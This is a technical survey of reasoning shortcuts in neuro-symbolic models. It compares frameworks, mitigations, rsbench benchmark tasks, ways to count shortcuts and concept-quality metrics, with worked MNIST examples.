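# Comparing remedies for reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models: benchmarks, results and how to read them

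## Reasoning shortcuts, the three main frameworks and the remedies compared

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. A neuro-symbolic predictor uses this combination for classification. Its neural part, the concept extractor, maps a raw input such as a photograph to concepts, which are discrete, human-readable properties such as the value of a digit or the presence of a red light. Fixed logical or arithmetic rules, called the prior knowledge, then link the concepts to a label, which is the final answer, such as a sum or "stop". This design is appealing because people can read the concepts, check the reasoning and reuse the concept extractor elsewhere. However, annotating every concept in every image is expensive, so training sets usually contain only labels, and nothing in them directly ties the output named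 "red light" to red lights.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. For each camera image, the car's network outputs three yes-or-no concepts: red light, green light and pedestrian. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network turns on "red light" whenever the image contains a pedestrian or a red light, and never turns on "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, so all its decisions are correct, even on a training set with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians. Then someone installs the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the vehicle may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If a person is crossing during an emergency, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance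 drives on.

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still gives the right labels. It is harmless to anyone who wants only correct labels under the original rules. It matters in cases like the ambulance, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the subject, describes others. The car's explanation for stopping may cite a red light on a road that has none. A formal proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is on does not show that it stops for people. If engineers later train the network on a task with stop signs, it may merge stop signs with its already corrupted "red light" concept.

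### The formal definition

Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for a vector of predicted concepts, $g$ for the true concepts, $y$ for the label and $K$ for the prior knowledge. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average log-likelihood of the labels in the data set $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x;K)$$

In their 2023 paper Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that satisfies two conditions at once:

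$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(\theta')\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^*(G\mid X)$$

Here $p^*(G\mid X)$ is the true distribution of concepts given the input. The likelihood condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. A network that learns wrong concepts and predicts labels poorly may improve with longer training or more examples. A shortcut already has the highest possible label likelihood, so further training on the same labels does not favor the correct concepts over the wrong ones.

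A simpler description works when every image has definite concepts and every concept vector leads to exactly one label. One can then describe a network that makes definite predictions by its concept map $\alpha$, a function from true concept values to predicted ones. The intended map is the identity. If $\beta(c)$ is the label that the rules derive from $c$, a concept map fits the training labels when

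$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

Any map other than the identity that passes this test is a shortcut.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a small example using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is the sum of two digits, and the training set holds just two pairs: a 4 and a 5 with label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with label 5. A network that handles each image separately could learn a relabelling map (2→4, 3→1, 4→3, 5→6), which gives the correct sums as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4. It could also learn a collapsing map (2→4, 3→1, 4→5, 5→4), which gives the correct sums too but sends both 2 and 5 to 4. Several mitigations (changes to the data, rules, loss or architecture meant to remove shortcuts) exclude only the collapsing map.

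A network can also split its probability evenly between two concept vectors that both fit the label. Such a mixture can still reach the best label likelihood, and the definition covers it.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes wrong concept maps from a cruder failure, in which a network satisfies a rule by never triggering it. For example, a network that never outputs "pedestrian" satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" on every image. This is mostly a risk when the rules supply the main supervision and labels are scarce. A shortcut in the sense above must also get the training labels right.

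### How the three frameworks use the prior knowledge

A framework is a method for joining the network to the rules. Three appear in most experiments on reasoning shortcuts: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. To illustrate all three, suppose that for one image the car's network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "green light" 0.1, and the correct label is "stop".

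DeepProbLog is a probabilistic logic programming language with neural networks as components. It computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept vectors that entail it:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x;K)=\sum_{c}\mathbb{1}\{(c,y)\models K\}\;p_\theta(c\mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the concepts and the label together satisfy the prior knowledge, and 0 otherwise. If a concept vector allows several labels, DeepProbLog divides its probability equally among them. The framework treats the concepts as independent given the image. In the example, only the vectors with neither a red light nor a pedestrian do not entail "stop". Their total probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. A label that contradicts the rules gets zero probability, both in training and in use. The number of concept vectors grows exponentially with the number of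 concepts, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit that is often compact enough to make the sum practical.

The semantic loss uses the same sum as a penalty during training:

$$\mathrm{SL}(x,y)=-\log\sum_{c}\mathbb{1}\{(c,y)\models K\}\;p_\theta(c\mid x)$$

For the example image, the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. A separate neural layer on top of the concept extractor predicts the label and has its own classification loss $\ell$, such as cross-entropy. The full objective is the average of $\ell+\mu\,\mathrm{SL}$ over the training set, where $\mu>0$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model doesn't use the rules after training, so prediction takes little compute, but the neural layer can output a label that conflicts with the extracted concepts.

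Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and turn logical connectives into arithmetic. In the usual version, "a and b" becomes $ab$ and "a or b" becomes $a+b-ab$. The whole body of prior knowledge becomes a function $\mathcal{T}_K$ that returns the degree to which the concepts and the label satisfy it. Training maximises that degree by minimising

$$1-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{T}_K\big(p_\theta(C\mid x),\,\mathbb{1}\{Y=y\}\big)$$

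For the example image, "red light or pedestrian" has degree 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as its probability. But degree and probability can differ. "Red light or red light" has degree 0.99, although it is logically equivalent to "red light", which has degree 0.9. Writing the same rule in a different form can therefore change the network's training signal. To predict, the framework takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that best satisfies the rules given those concepts. It avoids summing over all concept vectors, but according to Marconato and colleagues it is more prone to getting stuck in poor local optima.

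In 2023 Marconato and colleagues proved that if each concept vector determines one label, the three frameworks have exactly the same shortcuts among networks that make definite predictions. Suppose a network, given an image of a pedestrian, assigns "red light" probability 1 and "pedestrian" probability 0. DeepProbLog then assigns "stop" a probability of 1, the semantic loss is 0, and the fuzzy degree of satisfaction is 1, which are all the best possible values. Changing the framework cannot remove these shortcuts, but it can change which one a network learns, because the losses differ while the concept probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, as they are for most of training.

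### The four causes

The same paper traces shortcuts to the prior knowledge, the training data, the loss and the architecture of the concept extractor. Each of these factors corresponds to a part of the test that a concept map must pass.

The prior knowledge fixes $\beta$, and some rules are much less ambiguous than others. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules over two binary concepts. Under $Y=2C_1+C_2$, each of the four concept vectors has its own label, so correct labels require correct concepts. Under $Y=C_1\lor C_2$, three of the four vectors share the label 1, so a network can confuse those three and still predict the correct label.

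The training data determines which vectors $g$ the test applies to. In the digit example, adding the pairs (5, 5) with label 10 and (5, 3) with label 8 to the training set removes every shortcut. The first new pair forces 5→5, the second then forces 3→3, and the original pairs determine 4 and 2. More coverage does not always help this much. When the label is the parity of three bits, four concept vectors lead to each label, and shortcuts survive even if the training set contains all eight vectors.

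The loss determines which concept maps are optimal. If it rewards only correct labels, any map that produces them is optimal, but an extra term can penalise such maps. The architecture limits which maps the network can represent. For example, a network that takes both digit images together can swap the left and right digits without changing the sum, but one that processes each image separately cannot.

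### Ten mitigations

Researchers have proposed about ten mitigations, each of which acts mainly on one of these causes. New ones continue to appear. For example, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) draws a soft prior over concepts from an ontology.

| Mitigation | Acts on | What it adds | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
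| Editing the rules | Prior knowledge | Extra constraints | Domain expertise |
| Multi-task learning | Prior knowledge | Further tasks over the same concepts | Labels and rules for each task |
| Concept supervision | Training data | Loss on annotated concepts | Concept annotations |
| Prototypes | Loss | Classification by distance to labelled examples | A few labelled examples |
| Abductive pseudo-labels | Loss | Concept targets inferred from labels | A distance between concept vectors |
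| Reconstruction | Loss | Penalty for failing to rebuild the input | No annotations, but a decoder network |
| Entropy maximisation | Loss | Penalty for uneven use of concept values | Nothing beyond a weight |
| Smoothing | Loss or architecture | Limit on confidence in concepts | A temperature or penalty weight |
| Contrastive learning | Loss | Agreement between altered copies of an input | Alterations that preserve the concepts |
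| Disentanglement | Architecture | Separate processing of each object | A way to isolate objects |

The most direct remedy is to edit the rules. In the driving example, one could add a rule that a red light and a green light exclude each other. A network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians then breaks this rule on any image of a person in front of a green light, provided the training set has such images. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, automate the search. Their algorithm checks whether the constraints allow only the intended concept map and, if not, adds more until they do. In their example, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the constraints require the outputs for 0 and 3 to sum to 3, and likewise those for 1 and 2. A network could swap 1 and 2, so they add the constraint that the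 output for 1 must equal 1. This constraint is a concept annotation in the form of a rule, and someone has to know it. Some prior knowledge can't be edited in this way. For example, adding a constraint to addition would change what addition means.

Multi-task learning trains one concept extractor on several tasks that share the same concepts but have different rules, and averages the losses. A concept map must then satisfy $\beta_t(\alpha(g))=\beta_t(g)$ for every task $t$, as if a single task had all the rules joined by "and". The choice of tasks matters a great deal. In the digit example, adding the task of predicting whether the first digit is greater than the second excludes the relabelling map, which turns the pair 3, 2 into 1, 4. But the map 2→1, 3→4, 4→3, 5→6 still passes. Marconato and colleagues recommend the product as the second task and write that only the intended map then remains.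 That is not quite right for these two pairs, because sums and products both ignore order, so a network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. Excluding every map except the identity requires the sum, the product and the comparison together.

With concept supervision, people annotate the true concepts for some of the training inputs. The loss gains a cross-entropy term over the set $I$ of annotated concepts:

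$$-\sum_{i\in I}\log p_\theta(C_i=g_i\mid x)$$

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, used a squared error instead, for the same purpose. If the annotations cover every concept in every possible combination, only the identity map remains. With fewer annotations, a flexible network can fit the annotated combinations and still be wrong on the rest. The longer 2023 paper classifies this mitigation under training data, while the 2026 overview classifies it under the loss. Either is defensible, since the annotations are new data and the extra loss term uses them.

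Prototypes need far fewer annotations. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network $f$ that turns each input into an embedding, a point in a vector space. For each concept value $v$ they average the embeddings of a small set $S_v$ of labelled examples to get a centroid $m_v$, and they classify new inputs by their distance to the centroids:

$$m_v=\frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{x\in S_v}f(x),\qquad p_\theta(v\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-m_v\rVert^2)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-m_{v'}\rVert^2)}$$

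Training adds $-\log p_\theta(v\mid x)$ for any labelled examples not used for the centroids, while the framework's own loss covers the remaining data. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) illustrates the idea with digit addition. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, and the label cannot distinguish them, but with one labelled image per digit, only the correct pair resembles its anchors. When values are mutually exclusive, the method needs labelled examples of only two and places the missing centroids at random around the mean of the known ones. The method assumes that inputs with the same concept form clusters in the embedding space, which is more plausible for digits than for street scenes.

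Abductive pseudo-labels come from Abductive Learning, a framework in its own right that works backwards from the label. It takes the network's most probable concept vector $\bar{c}$ and looks for the nearest vector that entails the correct label:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\min_{c'}\,d(\bar{c},c')\quad\text{subject to}\quad(c',y)\models K$$

The network then trains on $\hat{c}$ as if it were an annotation, by maximising $\log p_\theta(\hat{c}\mid x)$. People must choose the distance $d$, but they don't have to annotate anything. However, $\hat{c}$ may still be wrong. If the network outputs (8, 3) for a pair with sum 10, and $d$ counts the digits that change, then (8, 2) and (7, 3) are equally near, so $d$ doesn't determine which to choose.

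The remaining additions to the loss need no concept labels. Reconstruction attaches a decoder, a second network with parameters $\psi$ that tries to rebuild the input from the concepts and some extra variables $z$ for style, such as handwriting. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{(c,z)\sim p_\theta(c,z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\psi(x\mid c,z)\big]$$

The collapsing map does badly here because it labels both 2s and 5s as 4, so the decoder cannot determine which digit to draw. The relabelling map gives each of the four digits a different label and avoids the penalty. The method also assumes that style and concepts stay separate. If $z$ encodes the identity of the digit, the decoder can rebuild the image without the concepts. Rebuilding a street scene is much harder than rebuilding a digit, and may require bounding boxes or segmentation masks.

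Entropy maximisation pushes the network to use all the available concept values. One version adds the term

$$1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H\big[p_\theta(C_i)\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, $p_\theta(C_i)$ is the average prediction for concept $i$ over a batch of inputs, and $H$ is the Shannon entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The term vanishes when every value is equally common. This costs almost nothing to implement, but no theorem shows that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and it pulls in the wrong direction if some concepts really are rare. In the digit example it favours the relabelling map over the collapsing one and is indifferent between the relabelling map and the truth.

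Smoothing acts on each prediction separately. It keeps the most and least probable concept vectors close in probability, either by penalizing large activations or by dividing the network's scores by a temperature before they become probabilities. This rules out definite shortcuts but still allows mixtures. If two concept vectors lead to the same label, a network that gives each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly smooth and predicts the right label under DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, but may be wrong about the concepts half the time.

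Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an input, for instance by shifting or slightly rotating a digit, and trains the network to give them similar concepts while keeping other inputs apart. A common choice is the InfoNCE loss:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(x,x^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(s(x,x')/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are the two copies, $s$ measures the similarity of their concept predictions, $\tau$ is a temperature, and the sum runs over $x^+$ and the other inputs in the batch. The method has a similar effect to reconstruction. It needs no decoder and is easier to optimise, but it has no formal guarantee. Someone also has to choose alterations that leave the concepts intact, which excludes rotating digits by half a turn, because that makes a 6 into a 9.

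Disentanglement adds no loss term but changes the concept extractor to process each object separately, so that the predicted concepts of one object cannot depend on another. The distribution of predicted concepts given true ones then factorises as $\prod_j p_\theta(C_j\mid G_j)$, and the concept map splits into one small map per object, which greatly reduces the number of maps the network can represent. For two digit images, applying the same network to each is enough. In a street scene, someone must first supply bounding boxes or run an object detector, whose mistakes carry over into the concepts. Even perfect separation does not exclude the relabelling and collapsing shortcuts, because both maps treat each digit on its own.

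## Choosing a test task and counting its shortcuts before training

Standard digit addition is a poor test for comparing mitigations. The training set covers all 100 ordered pairs of digits, including pairs of equal digits. If one network processes both images, its concept map must satisfy $\alpha(c)+\alpha(c)=2c$, so $\alpha(c)=c$ for every digit and there is no shortcut for a mitigation to remove.

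A useful test task provably has shortcuts for the architecture being tested, and it has annotations of the true concepts, at least for the test images. The experimenter should also be able to generate data outside the training distribution, such as new combinations of familiar digits, where a shortcut often gives wrong labels.

### The rsbench tasks

The benchmark suite rsbench, released in 2024, provides tasks of three types: arithmetic, logic and driving.

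The arithmetic tasks use MNIST digits. MNIST-EvenOdd, which rsbench calls MNAdd-EvenOdd, trains on only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Its shortcuts would vanish if the training set covered every pair, so it isolates the effect of gaps in the data. MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums determine the digits 0 and 1, but the other two allow more than one reading of 2, 3 and 4. The task therefore suits tests of shortcut awareness, in which a model should be confident about 0 and 1 and uncertain about the rest. MNIST-Math combines several equations over the same digits and shows how far joint rules reduce the possible readings of each digit.

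MNIST-Half is small enough that its shortcuts can be counted by hand. If a network maps 2 to $s$, it must map 3 to $5-s$ and 4 to $6-s$. With outputs from 0 to 4, $s$ can be 2, 3 or 4, where 2 is correct and the other two are shortcuts. A network with ten output classes could use any $s$ from 0 to 5, so it would have five shortcuts on the same data. A published count therefore applies only to the range of outputs used to compute it.

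In MNLogic, images of 0 and 1 represent bits, and the label is the value of a formula that the user chooses, such as XOR (the parity of the bits). This task isolates the ambiguity of the rules. The Kandinsky task uses flat drawings of colored shapes, and its standard form has 18 concepts with three values each. Every object has both a color and a shape, so processing each object separately does not prevent a network from confusing color with shape. CLE4EVR applies similar rules to rendered three-dimensional objects, which are harder to recognize.

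BDD-OIA consists of frames from real driving videos, with about 16,000 for training. Each frame has 21 binary concepts and four labels: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. Researchers can use it to test mitigations on real images, but they can't generate new scenes for it, and the annotations have errors. Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that in many frames labelled "turn left", the concepts that would justify the turn are marked as absent. SDD-OIA is an artificial counterpart with rendered scenes. It is somewhat less realistic, but its annotations are exact and researchers can control which combinations appear in training and testing.

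### The counting formula

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues proved that one can count the definite solutions of such a task without training anything. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the family of concept maps that the architecture can represent, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ the set of true concept vectors that occur in training. The number of maps with the best possible label likelihood is

$$N=\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\bigwedge_{g\in\mathrm{supp}(G)}\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\Big\}$$

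The large $\wedge$ means "and", so a map counts only if it gives the right label on every training combination. The identity map always meets this condition, which leaves $N-1$ shortcuts. The theorem assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

A mitigation changes the formula by either adding a condition inside the braces or shrinking the family $\mathcal{A}$. For example, concept supervision adds the condition that $\alpha_i(g)=g_i$ for the annotated concepts, and ideal reconstruction adds the condition that $\alpha$ maps different concept vectors to different outputs. Disentanglement shrinks $\mathcal{A}$.

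### MNIST-EvenOdd in full

The 16 training pairs come from eight sums, each in both orders. If one network processes both images, a concept map is a list of ten values $\alpha(0),\dots,\alpha(9)$, each between 0 and 9, that must satisfy eight equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha(0)+\alpha(6)&=6 &\qquad \alpha(1)+\alpha(5)&=6\\
\alpha(2)+\alpha(8)&=10 & \alpha(3)+\alpha(7)&=10\\
\alpha(4)+\alpha(6)&=10 & \alpha(1)+\alpha(9)&=10\\
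\alpha(4)+\alpha(8)&=12 & \alpha(3)+\alpha(9)&=12
\end{aligned}$$

No equation mixes even and odd digits, so the two columns can be solved separately. For the even digits, let $a=\alpha(6)$. Then

$$\alpha(0)=6-a,\quad \alpha(4)=10-a,\quad \alpha(8)=2+a,\quad \alpha(2)=8-a$$

Since $\alpha(4)$ cannot exceed 9, $a$ is at least 1. Since $\alpha(0)$ cannot be negative, $a$ is at most 6. All six values from 1 to 6 work. For the odd digits, let $b=\alpha(1)$. Then

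$$\alpha(5)=6-b,\quad \alpha(9)=10-b,\quad \alpha(3)=2+b,\quad \alpha(7)=8-b$$

and $b$ also runs from 1 to 6. Any even solution can go with any odd one, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit the training data. The truth is $a=6$, $b=1$, and the other 35 maps are shortcuts.

The appendix of the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues mistakenly gives 7 × 7 = 49 maps. Its argument starts with ten candidate values for $\alpha(8)$ and excludes 0, 1 and 3. But 3 is possible, because all four even sums come out right with 0→5, 2→7, 4→9 and 6→1. The values 2 and 9 are impossible, because 2 requires $\alpha(4)=10$ and 9 leads to $\alpha(0)=-1$, so the possible values are 3 to 8. A solver that Takemura and colleagues ran on the same equations in 2026 also found 35 shortcuts.

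Every training pair combines a low digit (0 to 4) with a high digit (5 to 9), so a network can raise the low digits and lower the high ones by the same amount without changing any sum. It can use one amount for the even digits and another for the odd ones, each from 0 to 5, which gives the 36 maps. Five shortcuts get only the even digits wrong, all five of them. Another five get only the five odd digits wrong, and the other 25 get all ten digits wrong.

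Two of these 25 are especially instructive:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse onto 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Even-odd exchange | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The collapsing map ($a=b=3$) uses only three of the ten digit values. It turns 0+6 into 3+3, 2+8 into 5+5, 4+6 into 7+3 and 4+8 into 7+5, and it turns the four sums of odd digits into the same expressions. All the training sums stay correct even though every digit is wrong. The exchange ($a=1$, $b=6$) swaps each digit with the one five places away and uses all ten values.

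Both maps fail on most new combinations. Of the 84 ordered pairs missing from the training set, the collapsing map gives the correct sum for only eight (0+8, 2+6, 1+7 and 3+5, in both orders). The exchange gives the correct sum for 34, because its errors cancel when one digit is low and the other is high. A test set made up mostly of such pairs would make the exchange look much better than it is.

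The same equations show what some mitigations could achieve at best. If all ten digits must map to different values, $a$ and $b$ must each be 1 or 6 to avoid collisions among the even digits and among the odd digits. Two of these four combinations give the even and odd digits the same five values, which leaves only the truth and the exchange. Annotating the digits 4 and 9, as Marconato and colleagues did, forces $a=6$ and $b=1$, so only the truth remains. Annotating any other pair of one even and one odd digit would work equally well. If the digits must also map to different values, one annotated digit is enough, because the exchange changes every digit.

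Reconstruction does not quite guarantee that all ten digits map to different predicted digits. The formal condition compares whole concept vectors, which here are pairs of digits, and two more maps satisfy it. One keeps the odd digits correct and sends 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 to 4, 6, 8, 2, 4. Both 0 and 8 become 4, but in training 0 appears only beside 6, and 8 only beside 2 or 4. A decoder that receives both predicted digits can therefore use the other digit to tell whether a 4 stands for 0 or 8. Decoding each digit separately prevents this, so it is the safer design for this task.

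### How the count depends on the architecture

The rsbench suite includes a counting tool called countrss. It represents a concept map by Boolean variables and, for every training combination, adds a logical condition that the mapped concepts must give the right label. For the shared digit map above, 100 variables would be enough, one for each statement "digit $i$ becomes $j$". A model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula, then returns the number of maps that fit. According to the overview of reasoning shortcuts by Marconato and colleagues, realistic tasks produce formulas so large that they need approximate counters.

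For three bits and exhaustive data, countrss counts 6 maps for AND and 24 for XOR. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives $4^4\times4^4=65{,}536$ for the same XOR task. Both XOR counts are correct because they cover different families of maps.

One can reproduce the smaller figures by hand if each predicted bit depends on a single true bit, not necessarily the one in the same position. Since AND depends on all three bits, the three predictions must use different true bits and cannot flip any of them. Only their order can vary, which gives 3! = 6 maps. XOR also allows a network to flip any two bits, because two flips cancel. There are four ways to flip none or two of the three bits, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 maps.

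The 2023 figure allows any function from complete concept vectors to complete concept vectors. If $n_y$ vectors lead to label $y$ and the data is exhaustive, each of them can go to any of the $n_y$, so the count is

$$N=\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}$$

For XOR, four vectors lead to each label. The following table compares four families, counting the truth as one of the maps:

| What the network can do | Three-bit AND | Three-bit XOR | MNIST-EvenOdd |
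|---|---|---|---|
| Apply one map to every position | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| Apply a separate map to each position | 1 | 4 | 1,296 |
| The same, but outputs may read other positions | 6 | 24 | 2,592 |
| Apply any function to the whole input | 823,543 | 65,536 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

The figure is 1,296 because a left-hand 0 no longer has to receive the same value as a right-hand 0, which leaves four free values instead of two, each with six options. The last figure in that column counts only distinct behaviours on the 16 training pairs.

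The choice of family can reverse which task is harder. XOR has four times as many fitting maps as AND when each output depends on one bit, but AND has over twelve times as many as XOR when the network can apply any function. A comparison should therefore report the count for the architecture being trained.

With an unrestricted network, the other mitigations leave far more maps than sharing does. For XOR, Marconato and colleagues' formulas give 4! × 4! = 576 maps with ideal reconstruction and $4^3\times4^3=4{,}096$ with one annotated concept vector per label. Combining the two leaves 3! × 3! = 36. Sharing a single bit map leaves only the correct map and needs no annotations.

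Driving scenes can't be restricted so easily, because one network usually predicts all the concepts from the whole image. The count for BDD-OIA in the 2023 appendix covers the rules for moving forward and stopping, but not those for turning. Under these rules, one concept vector leads to neither action, seven lead to "move forward" and 280 lead to "stop". This gives a count of $7^7\times280^{280}$, or about $10^{691}$.

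### Certifying that no shortcut exists

Often the exact number of shortcuts matters less than whether there are any. Takemura and colleagues wrote a procedure to check this using answer set programming, a form of logic programming that searches for all solutions to a set of constraints. The user lists the network's outputs, the possible concept values, the constraints and the intended map. The procedure first checks that the intended map satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and searches for another map that does. If the search finds none, the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise, each map it finds is a shortcut that the user can inspect.

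A quicker check is to swap two concept values at a time and see whether every swap breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass this check, at least when the maps are one-to-one, but a task with shortcuts can pass it too. In their counterexample, three outputs must take values that increase by 1 modulo 3. Any swap breaks this pattern, yet (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) fit it as well as the intended (0, 1, 2). They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, so any method that works for every task probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

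They applied the procedure to eight rsbench tasks, with a cap of 10,000 maps. The last column of the table shows how many outputs their repair method had to fix at the correct value to remove every shortcut:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any map | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
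| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | no success |

Each search took well under a second. The shortcut in MNIST-XOR swaps 0 and 1, which preserves the parity of two bits but not of three, so this row is consistent with the count of one map for three-bit XOR. For MNIST-EvenOdd, two fixed outputs are also the theoretical minimum, because one annotation has only ten possible answers and cannot distinguish 36 maps.

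The lower half of the table is less informative. For those four tasks, the team used between two and eight synthetic examples instead of the full training set, and reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to eight. Additional training examples can only remove maps, so a count of zero would also hold for the full data, but where the count is large, the full training sets may allow far fewer shortcuts. On these examples, removing every shortcut from Kandinsky or BDD-OIA required fixing every output, which amounts to full concept supervision.

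Each repair step fixes the value of an output that was still free, so 21 steps should be enough for SDD-OIA, but the method still failed after 100. On CLE4EVR, the greedy version of the method never worked, even though choosing constraints at random worked in 80% of runs. These failures may come from how the team encoded the two tasks, so they are only weak evidence that the tasks themselves are harder.

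The certification procedure complements countrss. According to Takemura and colleagues, countrss goes through every possible true concept vector, and the full Kandinsky task has $3^{18}$ of them, or about 387 million. For a task that large, it is more practical to search for one shortcut first and estimate the number of shortcuts only if that matters for the experiment.

### Optima and trained networks

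All these methods count only definite maps, not mixtures of them. Under DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, counting definite maps is enough when only the intended map fits and the theorem's assumptions hold, because then no mixture can be a shortcut either.

More importantly, a count describes the optima of the training objective but doesn't show which one training will reach, if any. It weights every map equally, although a network may find some much more easily than others. For example, the three frameworks have the same definite shortcuts on exhaustive digit addition without disentanglement. Yet in the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, every near-optimal run of Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut, while about 17% of the semantic loss runs did not.

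Even when the count is one, a model can fail to learn the correct solution. In MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating the digits 4 and 9 rules out every solution except the correct one. But when Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with disentanglement and these annotations, and no other mitigation, it still got almost every digit wrong.

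## Choosing metrics and selecting models without concept labels

Label accuracy on ordinary test data cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, because the test images show the same combinations of concepts as the training images. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a network that recognises handwriting well therefore gets almost every test sum right, whichever of the 36 fitting maps it has learned. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, Logic Tensor Networks with disentanglement alone had a label F1 of 98.1 and a concept F1 of 0.3. Adding reconstruction, entropy maximisation and concept supervision left the label F1 at 98.1 but raised the concept F1 to 98.5.

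Other measurements separate these cases, although each misses something. The table applies five measurements to four maps that fit MNIST-EvenOdd, assuming that recognition is flawless and all digits are equally common. The last map assigns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 respectively, and each odd digit to itself.

| Concept map | Label F1, ordinary test | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Correct sums on 84 new pairs | Correct products on 16 training pairs |
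|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 100 | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| Collapse onto 3, 5 and 7 | 100 | 0 | 0.7 | 8 | 0 |
| Even-odd exchange | 100 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Even digits wrong | 100 | 33 | 0.5 | 21 | 8 |

### Concept F1 and the confusion matrix

If the test images have concept annotations, concept F1 is the most direct measure. For each concept value $v$, count the true positives (images of $v$ that the network reads as $v$), the false positives (other images that it reads as $v$) and the false negatives (images of $v$ that it reads as something else). Then

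$$F_1(v)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}_v}{2\,\mathrm{TP}_v+\mathrm{FP}_v+\mathrm{FN}_v}$$

and the concept F1 is the plain average over all values, so a rare digit counts as much as a common one. For the driving tasks, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, which introduced rsbench, instead compute one F1 score for each of the 21 binary concepts and average those. Concept F1 scores on digits and on driving scenes are therefore not on the same scale.

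As a rule of thumb for MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues treat a concept F1 below 95 as a sign of a shortcut. This threshold is cautious, because the 25 shortcuts that get every digit wrong score 0 and the other ten score at most 50. A score between 50 and 95 must come from something else, such as averaging over runs that ended differently, or ordinary errors. For example, DeepProbLog with entropy maximisation and concept supervision averaged a concept F1 of 88.0, and in one run it recognised almost every digit but failed on 7. Misreading only the 7 breaks the sum 3 + 7 = 10, so this is not a shortcut in the strict sense, and the average label F1 of 91.9 is also well short of perfect. The threshold does not work for driving scenes, because on BDD-OIA even a concept extractor that the team trained with full concept annotations reached only 60.3.

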